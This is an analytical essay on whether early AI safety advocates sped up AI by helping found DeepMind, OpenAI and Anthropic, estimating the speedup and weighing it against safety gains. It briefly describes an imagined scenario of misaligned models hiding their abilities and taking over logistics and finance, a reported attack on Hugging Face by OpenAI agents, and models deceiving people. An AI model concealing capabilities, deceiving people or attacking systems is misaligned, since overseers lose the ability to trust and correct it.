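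DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google for $650 million in 2014. They insisted that Google keep their technology out of military use and let an independent board oversee any AGI. Facebook had offered the founders more money but refused these conditions. Musk had also tried to buy DeepMind, and its sale to Google became one of his reasons for helping to start OpenAI as a rival.

### How OpenAI began

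Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014, and Musk recommended it on Twitter within weeks. In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, published two blog posts on the dangers of machine intelligence. He called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the subject. The people he thanked for reading drafts included Dario Amodei, Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI.

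Bostrom's *Superintelligence* probably mattered more to Altman than to Musk, who had been worried enough about AI to invest in DeepMind before the book came out. Both men were already interested in AI, which Altman had studied at university, but the safety community gave them an argument for starting their own laboratory.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tallinn had co-founded, brought AI researchers and risk advocates together in Puerto Rico. The conference clearly led Musk to give the institute $10 million for safety research, and it helped make the subject respectable. Its connection with OpenAI is much looser, because no known document shows anyone planning a company there.

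Emails made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI are the best evidence of the founders' motives. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was almost certainly no, and that it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project" for AI. A month later he proposed a laboratory that would aim to build the first general AI and treat safety as a basic requirement, and Musk agreed.

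These dates show that Altman proposed OpenAI before two events that more dramatic accounts treat as its origin, so neither was the source of the plan. Metz and colleagues describe the first, an argument at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, when Google co-founder Larry Page accused him of favouring humans over digital life. Musk later called that insult "the last straw". The second was a meeting of DeepMind's safety board on 14 August. According to *Book review*, Hassabis thought Musk and Reid Hoffman, another early backer of OpenAI, had used what they heard there against him. The two events may still have made Musk more determined.

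Altman had made much the same case publicly in his February posts before he made it to Musk. That makes it more likely that he believed it and wasn't just telling Musk, who had money and was known to fear AI, what Musk wanted to hear. It doesn't show that safety was his only motive.

The spring 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI did not settle whether Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had abandoned the company's founding mission, a question that Michigan Public (2026) described as central to the case. After three weeks of testimony, the jury decided that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits of his complaint (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict. Musk said he would appeal (International Business Times, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, 2026).

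The witnesses were also recalling events from a decade earlier, and some of them had a lot at stake. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reported that Shivon Zilis, the mother of four of Musk's children, did not corroborate his account of the founding commitments. Her testimony carries some weight because she had little reason to favour OpenAI. The emails are still better evidence of what the founders wanted in 2015 than their testimony in court.

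Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). OpenAI has said that other donors gave more than $90 million, which makes Musk's share less than a third of the total. His name may have helped more than his money when the new non-profit was trying to hire researchers from Google.

### Altman's compliment to Yudkowsky

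Yudkowsky has spent more than twenty years warning that powerful AI could kill everyone, as TIME noted. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding, and been "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". Altman added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize.

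Yudkowsky regards OpenAI's founding as a disaster. In 2021 he wrote that nothing else Musk did could make up for the damage it had done to humanity's chances of survival. He thought AI researchers had been developing a spirit of cooperation, and that Musk had destroyed it by making people compete over who would control the technology.

Altman's remark is weak evidence for so large a claim, even though he knows better than anyone why he started OpenAI. He was teasing a prominent critic, and it suited him to suggest that the critic was partly responsible for what he was criticising. Altman's blog posts and emails support the narrower claim that arguments from Yudkowsky's circle helped persuade him that a safety-minded laboratory should compete with Google.

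### Open Philanthropy's grant and OpenAI without the advocates

In 2017, Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, its largest grant of that year listed in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money, because the partnership would give it some influence over OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. It also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

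OpenAI was more than a year old when it received the grant, so the grant can't have caused its founding. The money was still useful, since OpenAI spent roughly $30 million in 2017 and Musk left early the next year after the other founders refused to give him control. With $10 million less a year, OpenAI might have turned to commercial investors a little sooner than 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion.

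Without the safety community's arguments, there was perhaps a one-in-four chance that Sam Altman would have started a laboratory comparable to OpenAI by 2017. He was ambitious, rich and interested in AI, but in 2015 he ran a successful incubator and could have invested in AI companies without founding one. Recruiting would also have been harder. Ilya Sutskever, a former student of Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's first research director, had turned down much larger offers elsewhere to join OpenAI. Without a mission to attract them, he and several colleagues would most likely have worked at Google.

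OpenAI's founding also divided the field, whose best researchers Hassabis had hoped to gather into one careful project. Mallaby leans towards thinking that a race would have come anyway. The reviewer of his book is not convinced, because much of Mallaby's own evidence suggests that Musk and Altman started it. The reviewer seems right about the race that took place, but a single project was never very likely, because Baidu, Google and Microsoft were already bidding against one another for three researchers in 2012.

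### Who paid for Anthropic

Anthropic had the closest ties to the safety community of the three companies. Dario Amodei, who had led the work on GPT-3 at OpenAI, left to start Anthropic in a group of about 15 that included Chris Olah, Jack Clark and Amodei's sister. Metz and colleagues wrote that Amodei thought the Microsoft deal was making OpenAI too commercial. Citing five people familiar with the attempt, they also wrote that he and others had tried to persuade the board to remove Altman and left after failing. In 2024 Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had not left because of Microsoft. He said it was more productive to pursue his own vision with people he trusted than to argue with someone else's.

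Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, also invested. The second round, in April 2022, raised $580 million. About $500 million of that came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and people around it, including its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who later went to prison for fraud. That $500 million was about 70% of the total raised in the two rounds.

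Commercial investors put much less money into similar companies. Cohere, a language-model start-up led by one of the transformer's inventors, raised $40 million in September 2021 and $125 million the following February. Without investors from the safety community, Anthropic's founders could probably have raised similar sums, but they would have had to train smaller models or accept money from a company such as Google sooner. The community's money mattered most in Anthropic's first two years, because Google and Amazon invested billions in 2023, after ChatGPT had made investors eager to fund AI.

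Anthropic could not have sped up GPT-3, because its founders built that model before they left OpenAI. It may even have slowed AI progress at first, since OpenAI lost some of its best researchers. But it may also have hastened the release of ChatGPT. According to *Book review*, OpenAI rushed ChatGPT out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Anthropic had built one by then but was holding it back. Without the rumour, OpenAI would probably have released ChatGPT within a few months anyway.

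The table grades how well the record supports each link, and separately whether the link changed anything.

| Link | Did it happen? | Did it change what followed? |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky introduces Hassabis to Thiel | Well documented by interviews | Doubtful, as Hassabis had other ways to reach him |
| Thiel's firm makes the first large investment in DeepMind | Well documented | Probably |
| Tallinn invests in DeepMind | Documented, but in later rounds | Doubtful |
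| *Superintelligence* influences OpenAI's founders | Documented by what they wrote at the time | Probably for Altman, less for Musk |
| The Puerto Rico conference leads to OpenAI | Weak | Unknown |
| Open Philanthropy funds OpenAI | Certain | Slightly, and after the founding |
| The safety community funds Anthropic | Well documented | Very probably, until 2023 |

### Whether large language models depended on these companies

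Most of the ideas behind large language models came from outside the safety community. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the type of neural network that nearly all these models use, in June 2017. Before OpenAI's first GPT, other groups had also tried training a network on plain text and then adapting it to other tasks. Google researchers did so in 2015, and the Allen Institute for AI and the teaching group fast.ai published successful versions in early 2018. In December 2017 a team at Baidu reported that errors fell predictably as models and datasets grew, more than two years before OpenAI's better-known paper on such scaling laws.

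OpenAI was unusual in how strongly it acted on this evidence. The table gives the size of notable models in billions of parameters.

| Date | Model | Developer | Parameters (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | GPT | OpenAI | 0.1 |
| October 2018 | BERT | Google | 0.3 |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1.5 |
| August 2019 | Megatron-LM | Nvidia | 8.3 |
| October 2019 | T5 | Google | 11 |
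| February 2020 | Turing-NLG | Microsoft | 17 |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 |
| April–August 2021 | PanGu-α, HyperCLOVA, Jurassic-1 | Huawei, Naver, AI21 Labs | 178–204 |

By early 2020, three companies with few ties to the safety community had built models larger than GPT-2. GPT-3, which came next, was ten times as large as the biggest of these. Huawei, Naver and AI21 needed about a year to match GPT-3's size, even though they could read OpenAI's paper on it. Google had more chips than any of them and could have moved faster, but it had less reason to hurry.

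Other experts were slow to see how much scaling could improve models. *Book review* says DeepMind underestimated scaling in about 2019 and fell behind for a while. Its founders' interest in AGI had therefore not been enough to make them bet on large language models. Bill Gates was still sceptical in 2022 and told Altman he would wait until a model could do something like pass an advanced school biology exam. A few months later, GPT-4 got 59 of 60 such exam questions right.

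OpenAI's confidence in scaling didn't come only from people worried about risk. Sutskever had seen larger networks succeed at recognising images when he worked with Hinton, and Amodei had seen speech recognition improve as models got larger at Baidu. Without OpenAI, both might have argued for bigger models inside Google.

Falling costs give a rough idea of how long the rest of the industry would have needed. The same trends that weaken compute thresholds over time, a halving of the computing power needed about every 8 months and of its price about every 24, together halve the cost of matching a given model every T months, where

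1/T = 1/8 + 1/24, so T = 6

A company willing to spend only 1/k as much as OpenAI would then have to wait

delay in months = T × log₂ k

Google trained T5 with about 3.3 × 10²² operations, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 3.1 × 10²³, or 9.5 times as many. If Google had never raised its budget, it could have afforded a model like GPT-3 about 19 months after T5, in June 2021, a year after GPT-3 came out.

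This estimate could be too long, because Google would probably have increased its spending, as it did. It could also be too short, because OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic found some of the efficiency gains themselves, and competition from GPT-2 may have encouraged the other large models of 2019. If costs had halved only once a year, the same calculation gives January 2023, more than two and a half years after GPT-3. Google would also have needed to try a model of that size on open-ended writing, which was not T5's purpose.

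Somebody would probably have sold a chatbot soon after a capable enough model existed. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, and Daniel De Freitas built a chatbot called Meena at Google in 2020, but the company would not release it. They left and opened Character.AI to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. This suggests that Google's caution would not have kept such products off the market for long, though by then GPT-3 had made it easier to persuade investors.

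### How many years the advocates gained

Adding up separate gains for the three companies would overstate the total, because each company helped bring about the next. It is better to imagine that the advocates had made none of their introductions, arguments or investments, with progress in chips and neural networks up to 2010 unchanged, and to ask when a model like GPT-3 would have appeared.

The answer depends mainly on whether Google and others would have kept building larger models without OpenAI to compete with. The table gives one set of probabilities for an assessor who thinks they would have, and another for an assessor who thinks building them took unusually committed believers. All the probabilities are judgements.

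| Without the advocates, a model like GPT-3 arrives | Others would have scaled anyway | Scaling needed believers |
|---|---|---|
| at about the same time | 40% | 10% |
| one year later | 40% | 25% |
| two years later | 15% | 40% |
| four years later | 5% | 25% |
| **Expected gain** | **0.9 years** | **2.05 years** |

The first column, which suggests a gain of a little over a year, seems somewhat closer to the truth, because the transformer, BERT and T5 all came from Google, and other companies were building larger models before GPT-3. The second column would be more accurate if most models from 2019 and 2020 were responses to GPT-2. DeepMind contributes to either figure mainly because it prompted the founding of OpenAI, and Anthropic contributes almost nothing.

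The estimate also assumes that, without the advocates, nobody would have started a well-funded AGI laboratory for other reasons. If there was a one-in-four chance that someone would have, and that laboratory would have removed the whole delay, the estimate falls to 0.7–1.5 years.

GPT-3 arriving a year earlier does not necessarily bring AGI forward by a year. Chips would have kept improving without it, so a company that recognised the value of scaling in 2021 or 2022 could have caught up quickly by spending more. If this catching up would have erased half the lead, the advocates brought AGI forward by about five months to a year. But if large investments in chips and data centres began only once people had seen what language models could do, much more of the lead would have lasted.

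## Whether early field-building did more good than harm

Field-building means recruiting, training and funding people to work on a problem, and persuading others that the problem exists. Some of the people who did this for AI safety also helped start the leading AI companies, and they probably brought AGI forward by five months to a year. If AI is more dangerous when it arrives sooner, that did harm, but the safety work they made possible probably outweighs it by a small margin. The margin is very uncertain, because nobody has measured how much danger is added when AGI arrives a year sooner, or how much the safety work removed.

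### Four verdicts

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 people who worked on AI safety, and some of them judged their own field harshly. Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI, said the safety community's record "quite possibly has been harmful for the world". Daniel Filan said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might think something was going wrong. Neither was certain, and Filan said only that the charge of contributing to a race felt "a little bit true".

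Others think that without the community, AI would have come somewhat later, but people would have paid far less attention to safety. One writer made this case online with an imagined history of a "quiet" path to AGI. The writer argues that somebody would still have noticed that bigger models work better, and that progress after a late discovery would have been faster and more careless. In the writer's view, critics of the early advocates are wrong to assume that the extra time would have been used to make AI safe.

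The sceptic in the 2026 argument among effective altruists thought the community had changed little for better or worse, in which case it deserves neither blame nor credit. If large harms and large benefits instead cancelled out, the community could do much better by keeping the useful work and dropping the rest.

On the most favourable view, the early community deserves credit for the people, organisations and habits of thought it produced. A commenter on a rationalist forum imagined that AI safety would have become a cause even without Yudkowsky and his circle, but that its members would have followed whichever ideas spread most easily, avoided arguments with their allies and panicked too much to think. One reader replied that members of most subcultures consider themselves unusually virtuous. Another thought the commenter's description fitted community members who now work for AI companies.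 A third said the community had mostly attracted careful people rather than made people careful. If so, it deserves credit for bringing them to the problem, but less for how well they reason about it.

### The quiet history taken apart

In the imagined history, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never exist. Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese companies develop language models as dull office software, and the public discovers them in 2025. Nobody warns of catastrophe, and companies respond to accidents by adding monitoring dashboards. By 2027 the companies are spending billions of dollars on much larger models and using them internally. Nobody notices that these models are misaligned and hide some of their abilities, and people gradually give them control of logistics and finance.

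The writer acknowledges that this is a story and not evidence. Some of its assumptions have support in the record all the same.

| Assumption | Support |
|---|---|
| The main inventions still arrive | Strong. Researchers outside the safety community produced the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition and the transformer |
| Nobody tries very large models for years | Mixed. Nvidia, Google and Microsoft all built models larger than GPT-2 before GPT-3 came out, though perhaps in response to GPT-2 |
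| Companies leave safeguards to their customers | Weak. Google used people's ratings to improve LaMDA, and Microsoft had learned from Tay what an offensive chatbot could cost |
| A late start leads to faster progress | Partial. Falling costs make some catching up likely |
| Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell never worry about AI | Invention |
| ASML licenses its most advanced technology to other companies | Invention |
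| Nobody notices that models deceive people | Invention, and doubtful, since Facebook's researchers noticed a simple case in 2017 |

The imagined world is quiet largely because of the assumption about Hinton and Russell. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines might eventually take control, and in 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described machines that design ever better machines. When Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers, he said recent progress had changed his mind about how soon machines might surpass people. Without the early advocates, he might well have given the same warning once he saw models that good. But he would have given it later, and fewer researchers and organisations would have been ready to act on it.

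The story ends sooner because of an invented detail about ASML. During the pandemic, antitrust regulators push the company to share its chipmaking technology, so chips are plentiful when demand finally arrives. But the safety community had almost nothing to do with ASML's monopoly. Without the community, the monopoly would have remained, and a late rush to build bigger models would have run into a chip shortage.

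The idea of a faster late start is more plausible. In the story, a model as big as GPT-4 costs several million dollars instead of more than $100 million. That figure is reasonable if costs halve every year, since $100 million becomes about $6 million after four years. But a world that invested less in AI would also have had fewer of the better chips and methods that bring costs down, so it probably would not have caught up completely by 2027, though it nearly does in the story.

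The imagined history is therefore a good reason not to assume that a later start would have saved every year of the delay. It is much weaker support for the claim that the later world would have been more dangerous, because the worst parts of its ending depend on invented details.

### What decides the sign

A simple sum shows where people who disagree about the net effect must differ. Let risk be the chance that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control:

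net change in risk = y × a − b

The net change in risk is ya − b, where y is how many years sooner AI arrives, a is the risk each of those years adds, and b is the risk safety work removes, with a and b in percentage points. Suppose AI arrives two years sooner, each of those years adds one point, and safety work removes three points. The net change is 2 × 1 − 3 = −1, so risk falls by one point. If each year instead adds more than 1.5 points, risk rises and the early work did net harm.

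The table shows how much risk each year would have to add for harm and benefit to balance.

| AI arrives sooner by | If safety work removed 1 point | If safety work removed 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| six months | 2 points a year | 6 points a year |
| one year | 1 point a year | 3 points a year |
| two years | 0.5 points a year | 1.5 points a year |

The speedup is the best understood of the three quantities, but estimates of it are still rough. An estimate of five months to a year is more favourable to the early advocates than the two years in the example.

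There is much less evidence about how much an extra year would reduce risk. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time to advance alignment. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. If two extra years would halve a risk of 10%, each year would reduce it by an average of 2.5 percentage points. Anyone who had brought those critical capabilities forward by two years would then have done net harm, even if their work had also removed three percentage points of risk.

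But Amodei thinks extra time is worth more in some years than in others. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not learn much about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He compares studying those weak models to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. On this view, bringing GPT-3 forward may even have helped. If GPT-3 came a year sooner and AGI comes only six months sooner, researchers get six more months with capable language models before AGI.

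Amodei has an obvious interest in this argument, since he led the work on GPT-3. It also leaves out how rivalry between the companies may affect the last year or two before AGI, when each month of safety research is probably most useful. If competition makes developers rush that stage, the early advocates gained time early on but lost more useful time near the end. Governments also need time to pass laws and train inspectors, however good the models are.

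Nobody has a good estimate of how much risk safety work removed. If the remaining risk is 10%, removing three percentage points would have meant eliminating nearly a quarter of the original 13%. That seems too much to credit to the changes on record, such as the earlier adoption of filters against biological misuse and of tests for whether models can act on their own. Most of these changes protect people from today's models and may do little about much stronger ones. A reduction of one point is more plausible, though part of it depends on what today's safety researchers do in the next few years.

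In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic's founders expected to reduce the overall risk from AI, compared with a world without the company, by getting rivals to copy its safety practices. When recruits tell him they joined because of one of these practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He acknowledges that this "race to the top" works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

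Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers those practices still badly inadequate. He also suspects that some job candidates praise a practice because they want to work at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how important the practice is. His main objection is that a company can set an example from second place. This is hard to answer, because Amodei accepts that the method still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead.

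If early safety work removed one point of risk but made AI arrive five months to a year sooner, it would break even if each lost year added between 1 and 2.4 points. The lost time probably came mostly from the years when models were weak, so the risk added per lost year is more likely to be below that range than above it. The verdict is therefore mildly favourable, though someone who thinks the race will cut short the final stage could reasonably reach the opposite verdict.

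The sum also leaves out the benefits of having AI sooner. Amodei, whose father died of a disease a few years before a cure arrived, hopes AI will cure most major diseases. About 60 million people die each year. If AI prevented a tenth of those deaths, having it a year sooner would save six million lives. In a world of eight billion people, one percentage point of extinction risk equals 80 million expected deaths, so the extra year would offset less than a tenth of a point of extinction risk. Medical benefits therefore change the answer only for people who think the risks are much smaller than assumed here, or the benefits much larger.

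### What insiders called mistakes

Judging whether early field-building did more good than harm means comparing the community's whole record with a world in which it did nothing. Insiders who call something a mistake are usually comparing it with a different scenario, such as one in which the community did its research but stayed out of the AI companies.

McLean asked about mistakes at the end of his interviews, which took place between March 2023 and February 2024. He adapted a standard list of questions as he went. He chose people partly for their seniority and the variety of their views and backgrounds, and partly because he could reach them.

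| Complaint | People who made it |
|---|---|
| The community relied too much on abstract arguments | 9 |
| It was too insular | 8 |
| It communicated badly with the wider world | 6 |
| The existence of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic is probably bad | 5 |
| Its members deferred too much to a few leaders | 4 |
| It was too close to the leading companies | 3 |
| It should not have called for a pause in AI development | 3 |
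| It neglected public opinion and government policy | 3 |

These counts are minimums, because not everyone discussed every topic. Five people criticised the founding of the companies, but the other 12 did not necessarily approve of it. All 17 took the risk of an AI catastrophe at least somewhat seriously, so McLean did not hear from people who think the whole field is misguided. Several people criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available. Gleave, one of the harshest critics, runs the organisation where McLean works.

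The complaints about abstract arguments and deference count against the claim that the community's great contribution was good habits of thought. Hubinger defended MIRI's theoretical work by arguing that researchers had no capable general models to experiment on at the time. That is a fair excuse, but it also suggests the early research itself removed little risk. Jamie Bernardi, another interviewee, thought OpenAI might have been good on balance because ChatGPT drew policymakers' attention to AI.

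Richard Ngo thought the AI safety community had been too eager for power. It raised large sums, sought influence inside companies and governments, favoured people who shared its worries when giving out jobs and grants, and kept information secret. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether people who do these things have good motives, so many came to distrust the field.

### When the founders asked to slow down

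In July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories included DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, Amodei and several of Amodei's co-founders, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’*. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted the means to slow down in future and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

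Amodei went further in September, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He wanted outside evaluators inside every leading company first, then coordination among companies in democracies, and finally agreements with authoritarian governments.

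People who think the field started a harmful race can treat the companies' calls for a slowdown as an admission that it did. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a trap in which everyone may be safer if all the companies slow down, but any company that slows alone risks losing. Defenders of the early community can reply that this is why it was good to have worried people in charge. We would expect these calls under either view, so they alone give little help in choosing between the two. Comparing these companies with others that lack their history is more useful.

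Support for the letter does seem to differ between companies. On the day of the letter, a copy of the signatures in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) listed 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI accounted for 76% of the 1,134 signatures, although Google and Meta have far more employees. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, opposed the letter the same day and called talk of AI doom and centralised control the greater danger, according to Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026). Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed, but he had come from OpenAI. In China, the Global Times called Amodei's later plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

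This is some evidence against the view that the early community changed little, but it isn't strong, because two non-profits supported the letter, which probably spread fastest among people who already knew one another. The companies also had different interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it, and objected to letting him set the pace. Critics cited by Huxiu instead suspected that former leaders wanted new rules because they had fallen behind. Self-interest may well have played a part, but it doesn't explain much if it applies equally well to companies that are ahead or behind.

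### What the calls have led to

Of the three steps Amodei proposed, the easiest has progressed the most. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access much like an employee's, and OpenAI has promised to do the same. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's essay but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

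Governments have been less willing to slow AI development. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could not pause because China would not, and President Trump also rejected a slowdown. The two countries have since set up a hotline for AI incidents, but it does not let them control the pace of development. The companies have not always helped. Axios quoted Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

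On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building its next model, until at least January. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that no security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve later ones. Hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

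The delay is probably costly, because Anthropic had just gone public and its investors expect growth. But Amodei announced it 11 days after the listing, when the company already had the $81.3 billion it raised. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported that the delay would last at least six weeks and that smaller research projects would continue. Earlier in November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before.

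The early advocates probably sped up AI development by five months to a year. If every leading company had stopped completely for six weeks, the pause would have offset between 12% and 28% of that. A partial delay by one company offsets much less.

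## What scoring past bets teaches about predicting impact

Most verdicts on early AI safety work come from people who already know how it turned out. A few funders and online communities have tried to be more systematic by scoring whole batches of grants, posts or forecasts. The results suggest that people who have already done similar work are better bets, but the results don't show which projects reduced the danger from AI. The best-known predictions about AI safety are hard to score because hardly any included both a date and a probability.

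### Scoring grants

The Long-Term Future Fund grants money donated by effective altruists, much of it for work on AI risk. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Nuño Sempere (2021) looked up the outcomes of 23 grants from two rounds, at least two years after the fund made them. He left out five more because of possible conflicts of interest. The fund had explained some of its reasoning for the larger round in *April 2019* (2019), so he could often compare the results with what the fund had hoped for.

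| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) met or beat expectations. That share would stay the same if every grant in the last row failed and rise to 74% if they all succeeded. Sempere relied mainly on brief searches of Google and two forums. When he found nothing about a grant, he first took that as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of these grants, he discovered work that was unpublished or hard to find.

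The scores also don't measure how much good each project did. A small project that did what it promised counts as much as one that changed the field, and a single grant could account for nearly all the good the fund did. Sempere was a little disappointed by the success rate, though he thought it might show that the fund was taking about the right amount of risk. One reader's first reaction was that so many successes meant the fund was too cautious. The table is consistent with both views because it doesn't show how much good the biggest success did.

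Sempere's most useful finding was that people with experience of the kind of work they proposed did significantly better. Some of that advantage may come from his method, since people with a public record are easier to find online. Robert Miles, for example, already made videos about AI safety when he received $39,000. His next nine videos averaged 107,000 views, up from about 20,000. Sempere acknowledged that views matter only if the videos produce researchers, donors or some wider change, which he could not measure.

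A later argument over a failed grant shows how hard that is. In July 2022 the same fund approved $100,000 for a video game about the stop-button problem, the difficulty of building an AI that lets people switch it off. In the discussion under *Review of past grants*, the grant's evaluator called it bad in retrospect and said it was made when effective altruists had more money than good projects. Readers then argued about an earlier game on AI risk that had drawn more than 450,000 players in 11 days. One reader knew of no lasting effect. Another knew several people who had discovered ideas about AI safety through it. A third had played it some months before reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and thought it had made the book easier to absorb. Someone tracing that reader's interest in AI risk to its cause would find the book but probably miss the game.

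Someone in the same discussion suggested spending 2% of a fund's money on outside evaluation. For a fund that gives away $1 million a year, that would pay $60,000 for a review of three years of grants. One of the fund's managers said it had commissioned some evaluations but was unhappy with the results.

Manifund gives experts budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 to pass on to projects they choose. In a newer review, *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Richardson asks what would have happened without the money, a question that Sempere mostly left alone. Four of these experts gave a total of $143,200 to the team that became Timaeus, a research group studying how structure forms inside models during training. Richardson thinks the team would probably have found other funding, so he credits Manifund with starting it several months sooner. That is a believable effect for an early grant. But he works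 for Manifund, chose to discuss grants he thought were great, and was asking readers to donate to the programme. He also counts a $9,000 grant for a survey of AI safety research as a success, although Neel Nanda, one of the two experts who made the grant, was less sure that it had been a good one.

### Scoring posts and forecasts

The forum LessWrong holds an annual vote on which of its posts have had lasting value. According to *The 2023 LessWrong Review*, members nominate posts at least a year old, spend a month reviewing them, and then vote. A vote of strength n uses n(n+1)/2 points, so a 1 uses one point, a 4 uses ten and a 9 uses 45. Each member has 500 points, enough to give at most 11 posts a 9, the vote for "crucial".

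According to *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, members nominated 671 of the year's 4,826 posts, reviewed 196 and chose 50. Only 363 people voted, and 135 of them voted on at least six posts. One author wrote six of the 50 winners. The proportions were similar in *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, with 50 winners from 6,264 posts.

LessWrong's review waits a year or more before judging posts, which removes some of the initial excitement, and its reviews give critics a reason to return to old claims. The vote measures what a small group of readers found important, and the winner can depend on who votes. One year, members as a whole ranked a guide to Covid risks first, while the most established members preferred a draft forecast of when powerful AI would arrive. According to *LessWrong Review*, the forum has also tried prediction markets on which posts the review will rate highly. These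 markets put forecasts on record in advance, but only of how popular posts will be with voters.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has recorded forecasts about its own grants. Its staff can attach predictions to a proposal, such as a 70% chance that a group will open offices in two more countries. In Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, the organisation scored 743 of them by the Brier rule, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

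score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy scored 0.217. The score has three parts:

0.217 = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250

The 0.004 is the penalty for poor calibration. Forecasts are well calibrated when, for example, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and these were very well calibrated. The 0.037 is the reward for telling likely events from unlikely ones, which is small compared with the possible 0.25. This may be because staff typically spent seconds or minutes on a forecast. They also seemed overconfident when they gave chances above 90%, but only eight of the scored forecasts were that high.

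Another 487 forecasts had come due without anyone scoring them. If those were no better than coin tosses, the overall score would worsen to 0.230. The person who made a forecast usually scored it too. GiveWell, which recommends charities in global health, has done a similar exercise with 198 of its 660 grant forecasts from 2021 to 2023, so funders outside AI also wait a long time for results.

Forecasts like these are mostly about whether a group will hire staff or finish a project. An organisation could get all of them right and still not know whether its grants made AI safer.

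### Old predictions about AI safety

In 2021 someone asked online which AI safety research had reduced the risk of catastrophe. Paul Christiano answered by imagining that a sudden jump in computing power had immediately made AI dangerous, and listing the existing work that would help. The table also includes his earlier expectation that debate would work on small GPT-3 models.

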